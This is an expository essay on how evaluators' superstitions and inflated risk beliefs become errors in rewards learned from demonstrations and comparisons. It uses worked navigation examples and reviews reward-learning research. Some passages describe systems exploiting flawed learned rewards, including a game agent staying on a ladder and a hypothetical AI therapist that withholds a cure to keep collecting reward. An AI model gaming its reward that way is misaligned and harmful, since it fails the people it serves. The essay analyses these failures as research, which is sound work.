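# How human superstitions and mistaken beliefs about danger enter learned reward models

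## Background: learning rewards from people, and why false beliefs about danger last

Reward learning is a group of machine learning methods that infer what a system should aim for from people's behaviour. The evaluator is the person whose demonstrations, corrections, interventions or comparisons train the system. These methods assume that people mostly choose what they want, so their choices are evidence of their wants. That evidence is misleading when the evaluator has the facts wrong. For example, a woman walks home from the station every evening along the main road because she thinks muggers wait in the park, although the path through it is much shorter and perfectly safe. A navigation system learns from her walks. If its designers have assumed that she knows how safe the park is, the best remaining explanation is that she likes long routes or dislikes parks, and the system will plan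 long routes for her even in cities where she has nothing to fear. She wants to get home quickly and unhurt, but the system has treated her false belief about the park as a preference.

Designers accept this risk because most aims are hard to write down. In chess, a programmer can give a reward of 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to every other (Van Roy, *Reward Learning*, 2025). Nobody has a comparable rule for scrambling an egg, or for a good walk home. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used it to learn route preferences and improved the quality of routes by 16 to 24 per cent worldwide. In their survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that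 the model had 360 million parameters and drew on 110 million trips. They list traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery among the things that travellers traded off. Travellers could weigh only how safe they expected a route to be, and those expectations may have been wrong.

### From choices to a reward function

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. A state, s, is the situation at one moment, such as standing at the park gate at dusk. An action, a, is something the person can do there. The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities with which action a in state s leads to each next state s′ in the real environment. The reward, r(s, a), is a number for how good or bad that moment is in itself. A person who plans ahead picks actions by the sum of all rewards to come, and the largest sum she can expect from a state is its value function, V(s):

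V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum is over all next states s′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards.

The term "value function" is easy to confuse with a person's values. In the ordinary sense, a value is how much an outcome matters to someone for its own sake, and the model's reward should represent that. The value function also depends on what the person expects to happen next. Standing at the park gate at dusk has a reward close to zero, but it has a very low V for anyone who expects to be mugged on the other side.

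Real people do not always take the best action, so researchers need a rule for how choices scatter. Most use the softmax rule, or Boltzmann rule, after a formula of the same shape in physics:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here exp is the exponential function, the sum runs over every action a′ available to the person, and β measures how consistently she takes the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to picking the best action every time. With β = 1 and two actions whose Q differs by 1, she takes the better one about 73 times in 100; with a difference of 3, about 95 times. Rawat and Rust show that economists reached the same formula by assuming that each person always takes the best action but has passing preferences that an observer cannot see.

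Inverse reinforcement learning uses the rule in reverse, to infer r from a person's choices. The usual algorithm starts with a guess at r, computes Q and the resulting choice probabilities, and adjusts r until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Rawat and Rust recount an early success in which Ziebart and colleagues (2008) applied a method of this kind to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in a test sample.

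Q depends on the probabilities p, which have to be supplied separately. The person chose using the probabilities she believed in, her internal dynamics, but most methods use the real dynamics instead. Economists call this matched-dynamics assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. Newer "model-free" methods make the same assumption implicitly. They work directly from recorded transitions without writing p down, but those transitions come from the real world rather than from the person's beliefs.

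Demonstrations suit walking and driving. With chatbots, and often with robots, evaluators instead look at two samples of behaviour and pick the better one. From many such picks developers fit a reward model, a function that scores states, actions or answers, and then use it to train or steer a system. The usual basis is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

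P(h preferred to h′) = exp R(h) / (exp R(h) + exp R(h′))

The two samples are h and h′, and R(h) is the score of the first. For a chatbot's answer, R is a single number; for a stretch of a game or a drive, it is the sum of the rewards along the way. The probability of each pick depends only on the difference between the scores. Developers adjust the reward model's parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, to make the evaluators' recorded picks as probable as possible. Van Roy credits Christiano and colleagues (2017) with popularizing this approach.

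People's expectations about the future also affect their comparisons. In Van Roy's example, a choice between two cars may depend on how well each will age. The sum of rewards along a clip leaves out what happens after the clip ends, so if people prefer a clip because it stops in a promising place, the learned reward is high for that place itself. Christiano's team saw this effect in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The system they trained on people's comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

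Even a small mixture of this kind can do great damage. Van Roy gives an example with three states. One state brings a large reward M, but the system can reach it only through a second state, which has a reward of −1. After collecting M, the system must wait a very long time in a third state before it can try again. If the learned reward adds even a twentieth of M to the second state, the best policy under that reward is to stay there forever, receiving a true reward of −1 at every step. A false fear is the same error with the sign reversed, where the learned reward penalizes a harmless state because of what the evaluator expects to happen next.

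### Belief, value and the reasons for caution

Decision theorists use expected utility to separate belief from value. An action's expected utility is found by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by how good or bad that outcome is, then adding the results. With a single danger, the expected loss is p × L, where p is the person's belief about the probability of harm and L is how bad the harm would be for her, given what she values. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 both have an expected loss of 1, so she has equal reason to avoid either.

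People can avoid something for different reasons, and one of these is superstition. A superstition is a false belief that some act or circumstance causes or prevents harm, such as the belief that a broken mirror brings bad luck or that a charm on the dashboard prevents crashes. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* similarly defines superstition as a belief formed from "a false conception of causation", and adds that most people hold at least one such belief and that this is not pathological.

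A folk safety rule is one that people pass on by custom or training, whatever the evidence for it. Many such rules are right. Keeping away from lone trees in a thunderstorm is good advice, even if the person following it cannot explain why, and a system that copies her caution has learned something useful. Some folk safety rules rest on superstitions, and the people who follow them may have no way to tell which ones do.

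A person can also be right about what causes harm but wrong about how likely it is. Sharks do bite swimmers, but someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred per swim greatly overestimates it. Risk aversion, by contrast, need not involve a mistake. Someone who turns down a coin toss that would win her £110 or lose her £100 may know the odds exactly. She refuses because her utilities give the possible loss more weight than the slightly larger gain.

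In principle, we could tell these cases apart by giving each person the correct figures. The swimmer and the owner of the charm would have reason to act differently if they believed the figures, but the person who refused the bet already believes them.

### Why experience does not correct the mistake

False beliefs about danger often last because a person who avoids the supposed danger never sees what would have happened. As the economist David Levine writes in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, "we cannot learn the consequences of things we do not do". Game theorists use the term "self-confirming equilibrium" for a situation in which everyone's beliefs are right about what they see but may be wrong about everything else.

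Some false beliefs nevertheless last much longer than others. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) asked which superstitions, by which they mean any objectively false beliefs, could survive among patient people who learn rationally. Their example is the second law in the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, which required an accused man to leap into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he escaped unhurt, the accuser was to die and the accused took the accuser's house. The law seems to rest on the belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine asked why anyone would go to such trouble when the belief that lightning strikes criminals dead would deter crime just as well and need no witnesses or judges.

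Their answer depends on who can test the belief, and how often. In their model, each generation starts out thinking that the norm is very probably true, but isn't certain. Under the lightning rule, young people commit a few crimes to see what happens, find that lightning strikes no more often than before, and the rule collapses. Under the river rule, young criminals face accusation and a real chance of drowning, so they learn that crime isn't worth the risk and give it up. The false belief is about a step after the crime: what happens to a person who accuses an innocent man. A witness can test that only after a crime, which is now rare, and she would probably never have another chance to use what she learned. So hardly anyone tries it and discovers that the river is as likely to drown the innocent as the guilty. In general, a false belief can last among patient learners only if it concerns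 something two or more steps away from what people normally do.

This result goes against the simplest explanation of avoidance. The park path is one step off the walker's usual route, and a patient, rational walker would try it some evening because a good result would save her time for years. But the argument depends heavily on patience, and Fudenberg and Levine note that impatient learners need not experiment at all. Their model also leaves out that someone killed by an experiment can't benefit from it. They assume that a family or gang keeps what a dead member learned, which is reasonable for Babylonian criminals but less so for a woman walking home alone.

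False beliefs about rare harms are also hard to correct, because a few safe trials provide little evidence against them. Suppose a swimmer thinks that one in 500 swims in a certain bay ends in disaster, when the true figure is one in 50,000. A hundred uneventful swims favour the truth over her belief by odds of only about 1.2 to 1, so she could swim there safely all summer and still reasonably keep most of her fear.

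Biologists have a different explanation, in which frequent false alarms can benefit an animal. Foster and Kokko (2009), in *The Evolution of Superstitious and Superstition-like Behaviour*, modelled an animal that must decide whether to treat one event as a sign of another, as when a rustle in the grass may mean a predator. The animal loses a little, c, every time it flees, and gains much more, b, when the predator is real. If p is the probability that there is a predator, fleeing is worthwhile on average whenever p × b is greater than c. If b is a thousand times c and one rustle in a hundred comes from a predator, 99 flights out of 100 are needless, but the average gain from fleeing is still ten times the loss. Foster and Kokko also considered an animal that cannot keep separate probabilities for every pair of events. Natural selection can then favour grouping harmless signs with dangerous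 ones, so that the animal reacts to some things that are never connected with danger.

Their model explains behaviour, but such behaviour does not prove a false belief. An animal or person who runs from every rustle may be responding sensibly to a one per cent chance of death. Something like a superstition in the strict sense arises only when they lump unrelated signs together. An observer who sees only the running cannot tell a sensible response from a superstition.

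Custom also helps false beliefs about danger last. *Behavior and illusions* reports an experiment in which participants replaced one another in turn. Superstitious behaviour was transient or declined among people who faced the task alone, but persisted better when participants learned from others, beginning with a confederate of the experimenters. The sessions were rather short, which may account for part of the effect, but the difference between the two conditions was clear. A newcomer who copies a rule from people who seem to know has even less occasion to test it than the person who made it up. Such copying is how many folk safety rules reach the people who later train machines.

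### Errors that lean the same way

Mistaken beliefs about danger are a problem for reward learning because people tend to misjudge the same dangers in the same direction. Purely random mistakes would do limited harm, since the softmax rule already allows for some inconsistency and, across many evaluators, one person's excessive fear would partly offset another's overconfidence.

In *Perception of risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1987) reviewed studies of how people judge hazardous activities and technologies. He found that much of the variation in their judgements followed two broad qualities of the hazard, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards rate high on dread if people feel they cannot control them, if they could kill many at once, or if they fall unfairly on those who get no benefit. They rate high on unfamiliarity if they are new, if people cannot observe them, or if they cause harm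 only after a delay. Laypeople's judgements of risk rose with dread in particular, while experts' judgements followed the expected number of deaths a year much more closely. In one comparison of thirty activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters in the United States ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them twenty-second.

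Slovic argued that laypeople mean more by "risk" than a count of deaths, so he did not conclude that the public was simply wrong. They also care whether the victims chose the exposure and whether the harm could spread to later generations. Some of the apparent error in their rankings therefore reflects their values, a larger L in the terms used above, and some reflects a mistaken p. We cannot tell from the rankings alone how much is due to each. A larger sample does not correct a mistake that evaluators share. If a thousand evaluators have the same exaggerated fear, developers can draw a more precise estimate from their choices, but it will still be wrong by the same amount.

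### What cautious people leave out of the data

Avoidance also leaves little evidence of how strongly a person prefers to stay away. Under the softmax rule with two options, the difference in Q is the logarithm of the ratio of the choice frequencies, divided by β. With β = 1, if a person takes the avoided option once in a hundred times, the implied difference is about 4.6. If she never takes it, the data put no upper limit on the difference, because a larger difference always fits better. The estimate then depends on whatever prior or penalty the designers added to keep it finite. An evaluator who mildly prefers to stay away and one who is terrified will produce much the same hundred walks if both avoid the option consistently.

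More elaborate methods have the same limit. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Kang and colleagues (2025) about a group of methods that learn by matching how often the expert visits each situation. These methods control their errors only for the states and actions in the expert's data, and leave the Q of anything else undetermined. This includes feared options, which the expert avoids almost by definition.

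The walker's recorded trips never go through the park, so a system that estimates the dynamics from those trips alone has no outcomes there with which to correct her belief about the danger. Designers could learn the park's real dynamics from another source, such as police records or the trips of less cautious people. But that won't improve their inference about her wishes if they still assume she knew the real risk when she chose the main road.

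## How a false belief about danger becomes a learned reward

A driver can reach work by a shortcut that takes 10 minutes or by a detour that takes 16. The shortcut crosses an old bridge, and people in her town have always told her that cars come off it. The true chance of an accident there is 1 per cent per trip, but she believes it is 20 per cent. An accident, such as one that leaves her with a scraped door and a morning of phone calls, would be as bad for her as losing 100 minutes. The detour carries no risk. Her only mistake is the probability, since she is right about the times and about how much she would mind an accident. A navigation system records her trips, and its designers use them to work out what she wants.

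### From the driver's choices to the system's reward

The driver plans with her internal dynamics. She counts the shortcut as 10 + 0.20 × 100 = 30 minutes and the detour as 16, so the detour looks 14 minutes better. Suppose she follows the softmax rule with a sensitivity β of 0.1 per minute. She then takes the detour with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × 14)), or about 80 per cent. If she had known the true risk, she would have counted the shortcut as 10 + 1 = 11 minutes and taken it on about 62 per cent of days.

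The designers have the accident records, so they put the true accident risk of 1 per cent into their model. Suppose they also know β. Under the matched-dynamics assumption, the driver knows the risk too, and someone who minds time and accidents as she does should usually take the shortcut. But she usually takes the detour. Carelessness cannot explain this, because a lower β only moves the predicted choices closer to half and half. The model fits her trips only if the shortcut counts as 14 minutes worse than the detour, or 30 minutes in total, so the learning algorithm has to change the reward until it does.

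How it does so depends on which variables the designers let the reward use. If the reward can depend on the road, the algorithm can add a penalty of 19 for being on the shortcut, since 10 + 1 + 19 = 30. If the reward can depend only on time and accidents, the algorithm has to raise the penalty for an accident from 100 to 2,000, since 10 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 30. Both rewards predict her choices perfectly, as do mixtures of the two, such as a road penalty of 10 with an accident penalty of 1,000. Her trips on these two roads are not enough to determine which reward is correct, a small case of an impossibility result that Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018.

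Now the council installs a guardrail that removes the risk entirely. A driver who hears about the guardrail and trusts it will take the shortcut, because it takes 10 minutes and the detour takes 16. The designers set the accident probability to zero in both versions of the system. The version with the road penalty still counts the shortcut as 10 + 19 = 29 minutes and sends her on the detour. No improvement to the bridge could change that, because the penalty no longer depends on the risk of an accident.

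The version with the inflated accident penalty does take the shortcut, and on this road it now serves her well. But on any other road, it will add up to 20 minutes to her trip to avoid a 1 per cent risk of such an accident, when it should add at most 1.

| Minutes | Road penalty of 19 | Accident cost of 2,000 | What the driver really wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the shortcut at the true 1% risk | 30 | 30 | 11 |
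| Cost of the shortcut with the guardrail | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the detour | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Worth spending to avoid a 1% risk elsewhere | 1 | 20 | 1 |

Data from more roads would help only with some kinds of mistake. If the driver is wrong about one bridge, an accident penalty of 2,000 will predict her choices badly everywhere else, and an algorithm that can fit either explanation will learn a penalty for crossing the bridge instead. But if she thinks every risk is twenty times its true size, an accident penalty of 2,000 fits her choices on every road, because 20p × 100 = p × 2,000, and data from more roads can't distinguish her from a well-informed person who dreads accidents.

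### Where the gap goes

The same calculation works for any Markov decision process. Write p̃ for the person's internal dynamics and p for the real ones. Her Q follows the usual formula with p̃ in place of p, so V is the value function according to her own beliefs. An algorithm that uses p has to produce the same Q, or it will mispredict her choices. One reward that does so is

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ [p̃(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

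The last term is the error. It is the difference between what she expects to follow from the action and what actually follows on average, weighted by how much she cares about it. For the driver, it is (0.20 − 0.01) × (−100) = −19, which is the road penalty. A false belief therefore distorts the reward most when the stakes are high. If she were equally wrong about the chance of meeting a red light, which would delay her by one minute, the error would be only about a fifth of a minute.

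Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, simulated users who moved around a grid and planned sensibly, but with wrong beliefs about where each move would take them. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method that used the real dynamics could not learn what these users wanted. The same method learned accurate rewards when it was given an estimate of the users' beliefs. The paper was motivated by everyday mistakes about physics. For instance, people tend to underestimate inertia, so they may skid on an icy road. The same mathematics applies to superstitions, such as a driver's belief that a bridge is cursed.

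### Small mistakes and large errors

People are somewhat wrong about most probabilities, so it matters whether a small false belief leads to only a small error in the reward. Theorists have proved some results in which the error stays small and others in which it can be large.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give the more hopeful answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They consider rewards of a fixed form with a few unknown parameters. They show that if a person's beliefs are close to the real dynamics, her choices will be close to the ones the model predicts, and that the expected squared error in the parameters is at most proportional to the remaining difference in choices. The second result assumes strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once an action starts to become less likely to be chosen as a reward parameter rises, it must not become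 more likely again. They also give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption.

The researchers also ran experiments in three small grid worlds, where a simulated person tried to reach a goal without getting trapped in lava and had a 30 per cent chance of moving in a direction she had not chosen. They made her underestimate that chance, and the error in the learned reward grew gradually as her belief got worse. They found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people also played the game, and tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. The learned reward became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to how these people actually played.

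These experiments are encouraging, but they differ considerably from the driver's case. In each, the algorithm had to learn only a single number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so it could not learn a penalty for a particular place. The false beliefs about slips also made the simulated person too bold, and Hong and colleagues did not test exaggerated fears. Their guarantee is weak when people plan far ahead. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit on the difference in choices is 80,000 times the largest gap between believed and real probabilities.

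Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the opposite conclusion for rewards of unrestricted form. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies (rules for choosing actions) in the same order. They prove that if the assumed dynamics differ, however slightly, from those the person uses, no algorithm of the usual kind can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. At 0.5, the two rewards are almost unrelated. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports that a small error in the dynamics does not ensure a small error in the reward. These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid the worst cases by restricting the rewards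 an algorithm can consider, as long as the true reward is still among them.

The driver's example shows how a small error in belief can greatly distort the learned reward. Suppose the real risk on the bridge is 1 in 100,000, she believes it is 1 in 1,000, and the accident is now serious enough that she counts it as 100,000 lost minutes. Her belief is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but she expects to lose 100 minutes per crossing instead of 1. An algorithm that can adjust only the penalty for the accident has to multiply it by 100. The bound of Hong and colleagues does not rule this out, because it grows with the size of the largest reward. When a danger is rare, the believed probability can be many times the true one even if the difference between them is tiny.

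### Comparisons of clips

When an evaluator compares clips of behaviour, a false belief about danger enters the learned reward through what she expects to happen after a clip ends, since she does not choose any actions herself.

Suppose a clip h passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to sₙ. Standard methods assume that people score a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it:

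score(h) = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(sₙ)

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people do not judge this way. In their example a robot should reach some treasure as quickly as possible, and every step costs 1. One clip shows a single step away from the treasure and the other shows two steps towards it. By partial return the first clip wins, −1 to −2, although the robot in it is going the wrong way. Most people would prefer the two steps. Similarly, a chess player who cares only about winning will like a clip in which her side captures the queen, because she expects it to lead to a win. Marklund and Van Roy therefore propose a score that includes the person's expectations:

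score(h) = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(sₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ)

The last term covers the final state and everything the person expects to follow it. In both models, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into the probability of each preference.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, worked out what happens when people judge by the second score and the algorithm assumes the first. Take two clips that each show one step from the same state s₀, one to state x and the other to state y. The person's scores are r(s₀) + V(x) and r(s₀) + V(y). The term r(s₀) cancels, so her preference depends only on V(x) − V(y). The algorithm's scores are r̂(s₀) + r̂(x) and r̂(s₀) + r̂(y), so its prediction depends only on r̂(x) − r̂(y). With unlimited data, the best fit makes these two differences equal. If a chain of such comparisons links every state to every other, then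 for all states

r̂(s) = V(s) + constant

The fitted reward is then the person's value function plus a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. With longer clips, it is a blend of reward and value.

The published theorem uses the correct value function, so it covers people whose expectations are true. But the steps above work for any function V, and so does the proof in the extended version of the paper (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025). False expectations therefore enter the reward in the same way as true ones.

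The driver from the earlier example now watches two short clips that start at the same junction. One ends at the entrance to the shortcut and the other at the entrance to the detour, and neither shows an accident. She expects the rest of the trip to take 30 minutes by the shortcut and 16 by the detour, so with the same sensitivity as before, she prefers the detour clip about 80 per cent of the time. The fitted reward therefore makes the shortcut entrance 14 minutes worse than the detour entrance. If she had known the true risk, it would have made the shortcut entrance 5 minutes better. Both figures are wrong as rewards, because being at one entrance is no better in itself than being at the other. Her false belief still shifts the result by 19 minutes, as it did in her demonstrations.

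With longer clips, the learned reward also depends on which clips the designers show. Marklund and Van Roy consider two actions with rewards of 0 and 0.5. If the worse action appears in a clip that ends somewhere with a value of 1, and the better action in a clip that ends somewhere with a value of −1, the clips' total scores are 1 and −0.5. People will prefer the clip with the worse action about 82 per cent of the time. If such pairs are common enough in the data, the fitted reward ranks the worse action higher. For example, if fast driving appeared mostly in clips that ended near places people feared, the reward model could penalize speed.

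People may also compare clips in a third way, by judging how good each action was compared with the best one available at the time. This quantity is called the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), and Marklund and Van Roy credit Knox and colleagues with the idea that people judge by it. If the person's beliefs are correct, a system that uses the advantages as rewards will still rank policies correctly. If they are false, the system will learn the policy that would be best if the world were as she imagines it. The driver gives the detour an advantage of 0 and the shortcut an advantage of −14, so a system that uses these as rewards will always take the detour, whether or not there is a guardrail.

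Marklund and Van Roy prefer their own model partly because an algorithm can use it to fit r and V separately, so that false expectations can go into V. Their main argument that the model describes people is that it is plausible, and they tested it on simulated choices. They cite the work of Christiano's team as evidence from real people.

### How a slight mixture can produce the worst policy

Rewarding a system for reaching promising situations can make it stop one step short of its goal, as in Van Roy's three-state example, which Marklund and colleagues work out in full. They call the three states the common state, where the system waits with a reward of 0, the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal, which has a large reward M. In the common state and at the instrumental goal, the system can either stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds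 only with a small probability ε at each step, while a move from the instrumental goal always succeeds.

If M is 100 and ε is 1 per cent, a system that always tries to move spends on average 100 steps in the common state, where the reward is 0, then one step at −1 and one at 100. It earns 99 points in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the most any policy can earn. A system that stays in the common state earns 0. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

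The table shows each state's value relative to the common state and to the average reward under the best policy. The last column gives a learned reward that is 95 per cent true reward and 5 per cent value.

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The instrumental goal has almost as much value as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. Adding a 5 per cent share of that value raises its reward from −1 to 3.9. Under the learned reward, a system that keeps going round earns (3.9 + 99.95) / 102, or about 1.02 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal earns 3.9. A system that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 at every step. With these numbers, maximizing the learned reward produces the worst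 policy instead of the best once value makes up just over 2 per cent of the mixture.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of mixing if M is large enough and ε small enough. For a 5 per cent mixture, their proof requires M above 3,600 and ε below 1/60, but much milder conditions can be enough, as in the figures above. When the algorithm learns from one-step comparisons and the learned reward is the value function itself, M need only be slightly above 1 for the same ε.

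Marklund and colleagues trace the failure to two properties of the environment. Some states bring a high reward, but the system cannot visit them often. Other states have a high value and are easy to visit often, but bring a reward well below average. Montezuma's Revenge has both properties, because a player who finishes the level cannot go back and finish it again, but can stand on the top rung of the ladder for as long as she likes. Marklund and colleagues have proved their theorem only for the three-state example. They expect similar problems in more complicated environments, but acknowledge that a real reward model is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

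The person in this example has true beliefs, and a false fear of the instrumental goal would do less damage than her accurate hope does. The system passes through the instrumental goal state only once per circuit, so the learned reward there would have to fall below about −100 before staying in the common state became better.

A false belief that an action prevents harm is more dangerous when the action can be repeated. Suppose a driver thinks that touching the charm on her dashboard makes the next trip safer. She highly values the moment after she touches it, so if she compares short clips, the fitted reward will be high for that moment. The car can arrive at work only once a morning, but a robotic assistant could touch the charm any number of times, and if it maximized this reward, it might never set off.

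Marklund and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in medicine. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to put off a compulsion, such as checking a lock, for a minute and then for longer and longer. A reward model trained on therapists' comparisons of transcripts would probably give some reward for each short delay. A cured patient stops coming and brings no further reward, so an AI therapist that maximized total reward could do best by repeating the short delays and never moving on to the longer ones that cure people.

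### When the error does harm

How much a wrong reward matters depends on what developers use it for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate an expert and using it to find out what someone wants. For imitation, the reward need not match the expert's real intentions as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour. If the bridge stays as it is and the navigation system only suggests the routes the driver would have chosen, either version of the learned reward will work. She still loses time because of her mistake, but no more than she did without the system.

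*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains why a reward that works perfectly in one environment can fail in another, as the guardrail example showed. Earlier researchers had proved that adding a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state, does not change the best policy. The system gains Φ when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, so it cannot gain extra reward by going round in circles. A plain bonus for being in a promising state is not subtracted when the system leaves, so the system in the three-state example could collect it at every step.

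But a learned reward often depends only on the state and the action, so its term for the next state is based on where the action used to lead. When the dynamics change, the action leads somewhere else, but the bonus stays the same.

Fu and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Copying behaviour directly came close to the best possible performance with the intact ant. The researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The copied policy could not move the altered ant forward and scored −59, whereas an ant trained on the true reward scored 316. An ant trained on a learned reward that could depend only on the current state scored 130. In a second test, the researchers moved the gap in a maze from one side of a wall to the other. Learned rewards that could depend on actions encouraged the system to take the old path, which was now blocked.

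Their remedy relies on the demonstrator behaving well in the real dynamics, as their simulated experts did. It would not help the driver, because a penalty for being on the shortcut depends only on the current state and so satisfies their restriction, but is still wrong. Hong and colleagues add that some environments greatly amplify small errors in a reward. They therefore give no guarantee about how well a system will perform in an environment its designers cannot foresee.

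Strong optimization can also make things worse when nothing in the environment has changed. The driver still takes the shortcut on about one day in five. At the true risk, each trip comes to 16 minutes by the detour and 11 by the shortcut, so she averages about 15. A system that maximizes either version of the learned reward takes the detour every day. It does slightly worse than she did because it has learned her mistake and acts on it more consistently.

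## Why behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs from values

The driver who avoids the bridge believes the risk of an accident is 20 per cent and considers an accident as bad as losing 100 minutes. Her choices depend only on the product of these two numbers, an expected loss of 20 minutes. The product is the same for a driver who puts the risk at 2 per cent and minds an accident ten times as much as she does, and for one who knows that the true risk is 1 per cent and minds it twenty times as much. All three take the detour equally often, so an observer could not tell them apart even after watching a lifetime of their trips on these roads.

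The table shows how many minutes each driver would count for the shortcut if something changed.

| Believed risk, cost of an accident | Now | Shortcut takes 2 minutes longer | She trusts a guardrail to remove the risk | She accepts the true risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 100 minutes | 30 | 32 | 10 | 11 |
| 2%, 1,000 minutes | 30 | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| 1%, 2,000 minutes | 30 | 32 | 10 | 30 |

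All three drivers would react in the same way to slower traffic or to the guardrail. Their reactions differ only when they are given the correct figure (last column). The driver who believed the risk was 20 per cent would then usually switch to the shortcut, while the other two would usually stay on the detour. A navigation system has to identify which of the three a driver is before it can treat her caution as a mistake.

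### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result that allows people to be irrational in any way. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's beliefs, reasoning and biases. Together they produce the person's policy, and an observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from that policy.

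Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows the environment perfectly and already knows what a person would do in every state, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. Even for this observer, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed policy.

Suppose a driver always takes the detour. She could be a perfect planner with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She could also have the negative of that reward and an anti-rational planner, which always picks the action with the lowest reward. Or she could have a reward of zero everywhere and an indifferent planner, which takes the detour whatever the reward. Reversing both her real reward and her real planner also produces the same behaviour, but it describes a driver who wants accidents and delays and whose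 planner works against those wants.

A system that has to act on one of these rewards could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues (2017) about regret, which is how far the system falls short of the best result it could have achieved. If every reward function remains possible, whatever the system does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half the largest regret possible.

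### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They argue that the false splits are about as simple as any split can be. A program that describes a fitting planner and reward needs only a few more lines to produce the policy, because it can run the planner on the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines are also enough to turn the policy into any of the false splits, for example by giving a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. Reversing the true pair adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so simplicity barely distinguishes a driver who dislikes accidents from one who wants them.

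A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. The argument therefore assumes a reasonable language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count a program's running time, and found that these did not solve the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is probably more complicated than the false ones, because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds.

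A serious objection to the conjecture is that each false split contains a full description of the person's behaviour, which is also complicated. If that behaviour really comes from goals, beliefs and biases, the shortest program that produces it may run the true pair, which would make the false splits slightly longer than the true one. The argument for the conjecture also seems to prove too much, because it would apply to physics as well. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet physicists still have good reason to look for simple laws.

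I think the objection succeeds against the conjecture but does little for reward learning. Many false accounts of a person's beliefs and values would still be nearly the same length as the true one, including its mirror image. The shortest program for a human brain might also have no separate part for goals, in which case someone would have to decide which parts count as what the person wants.

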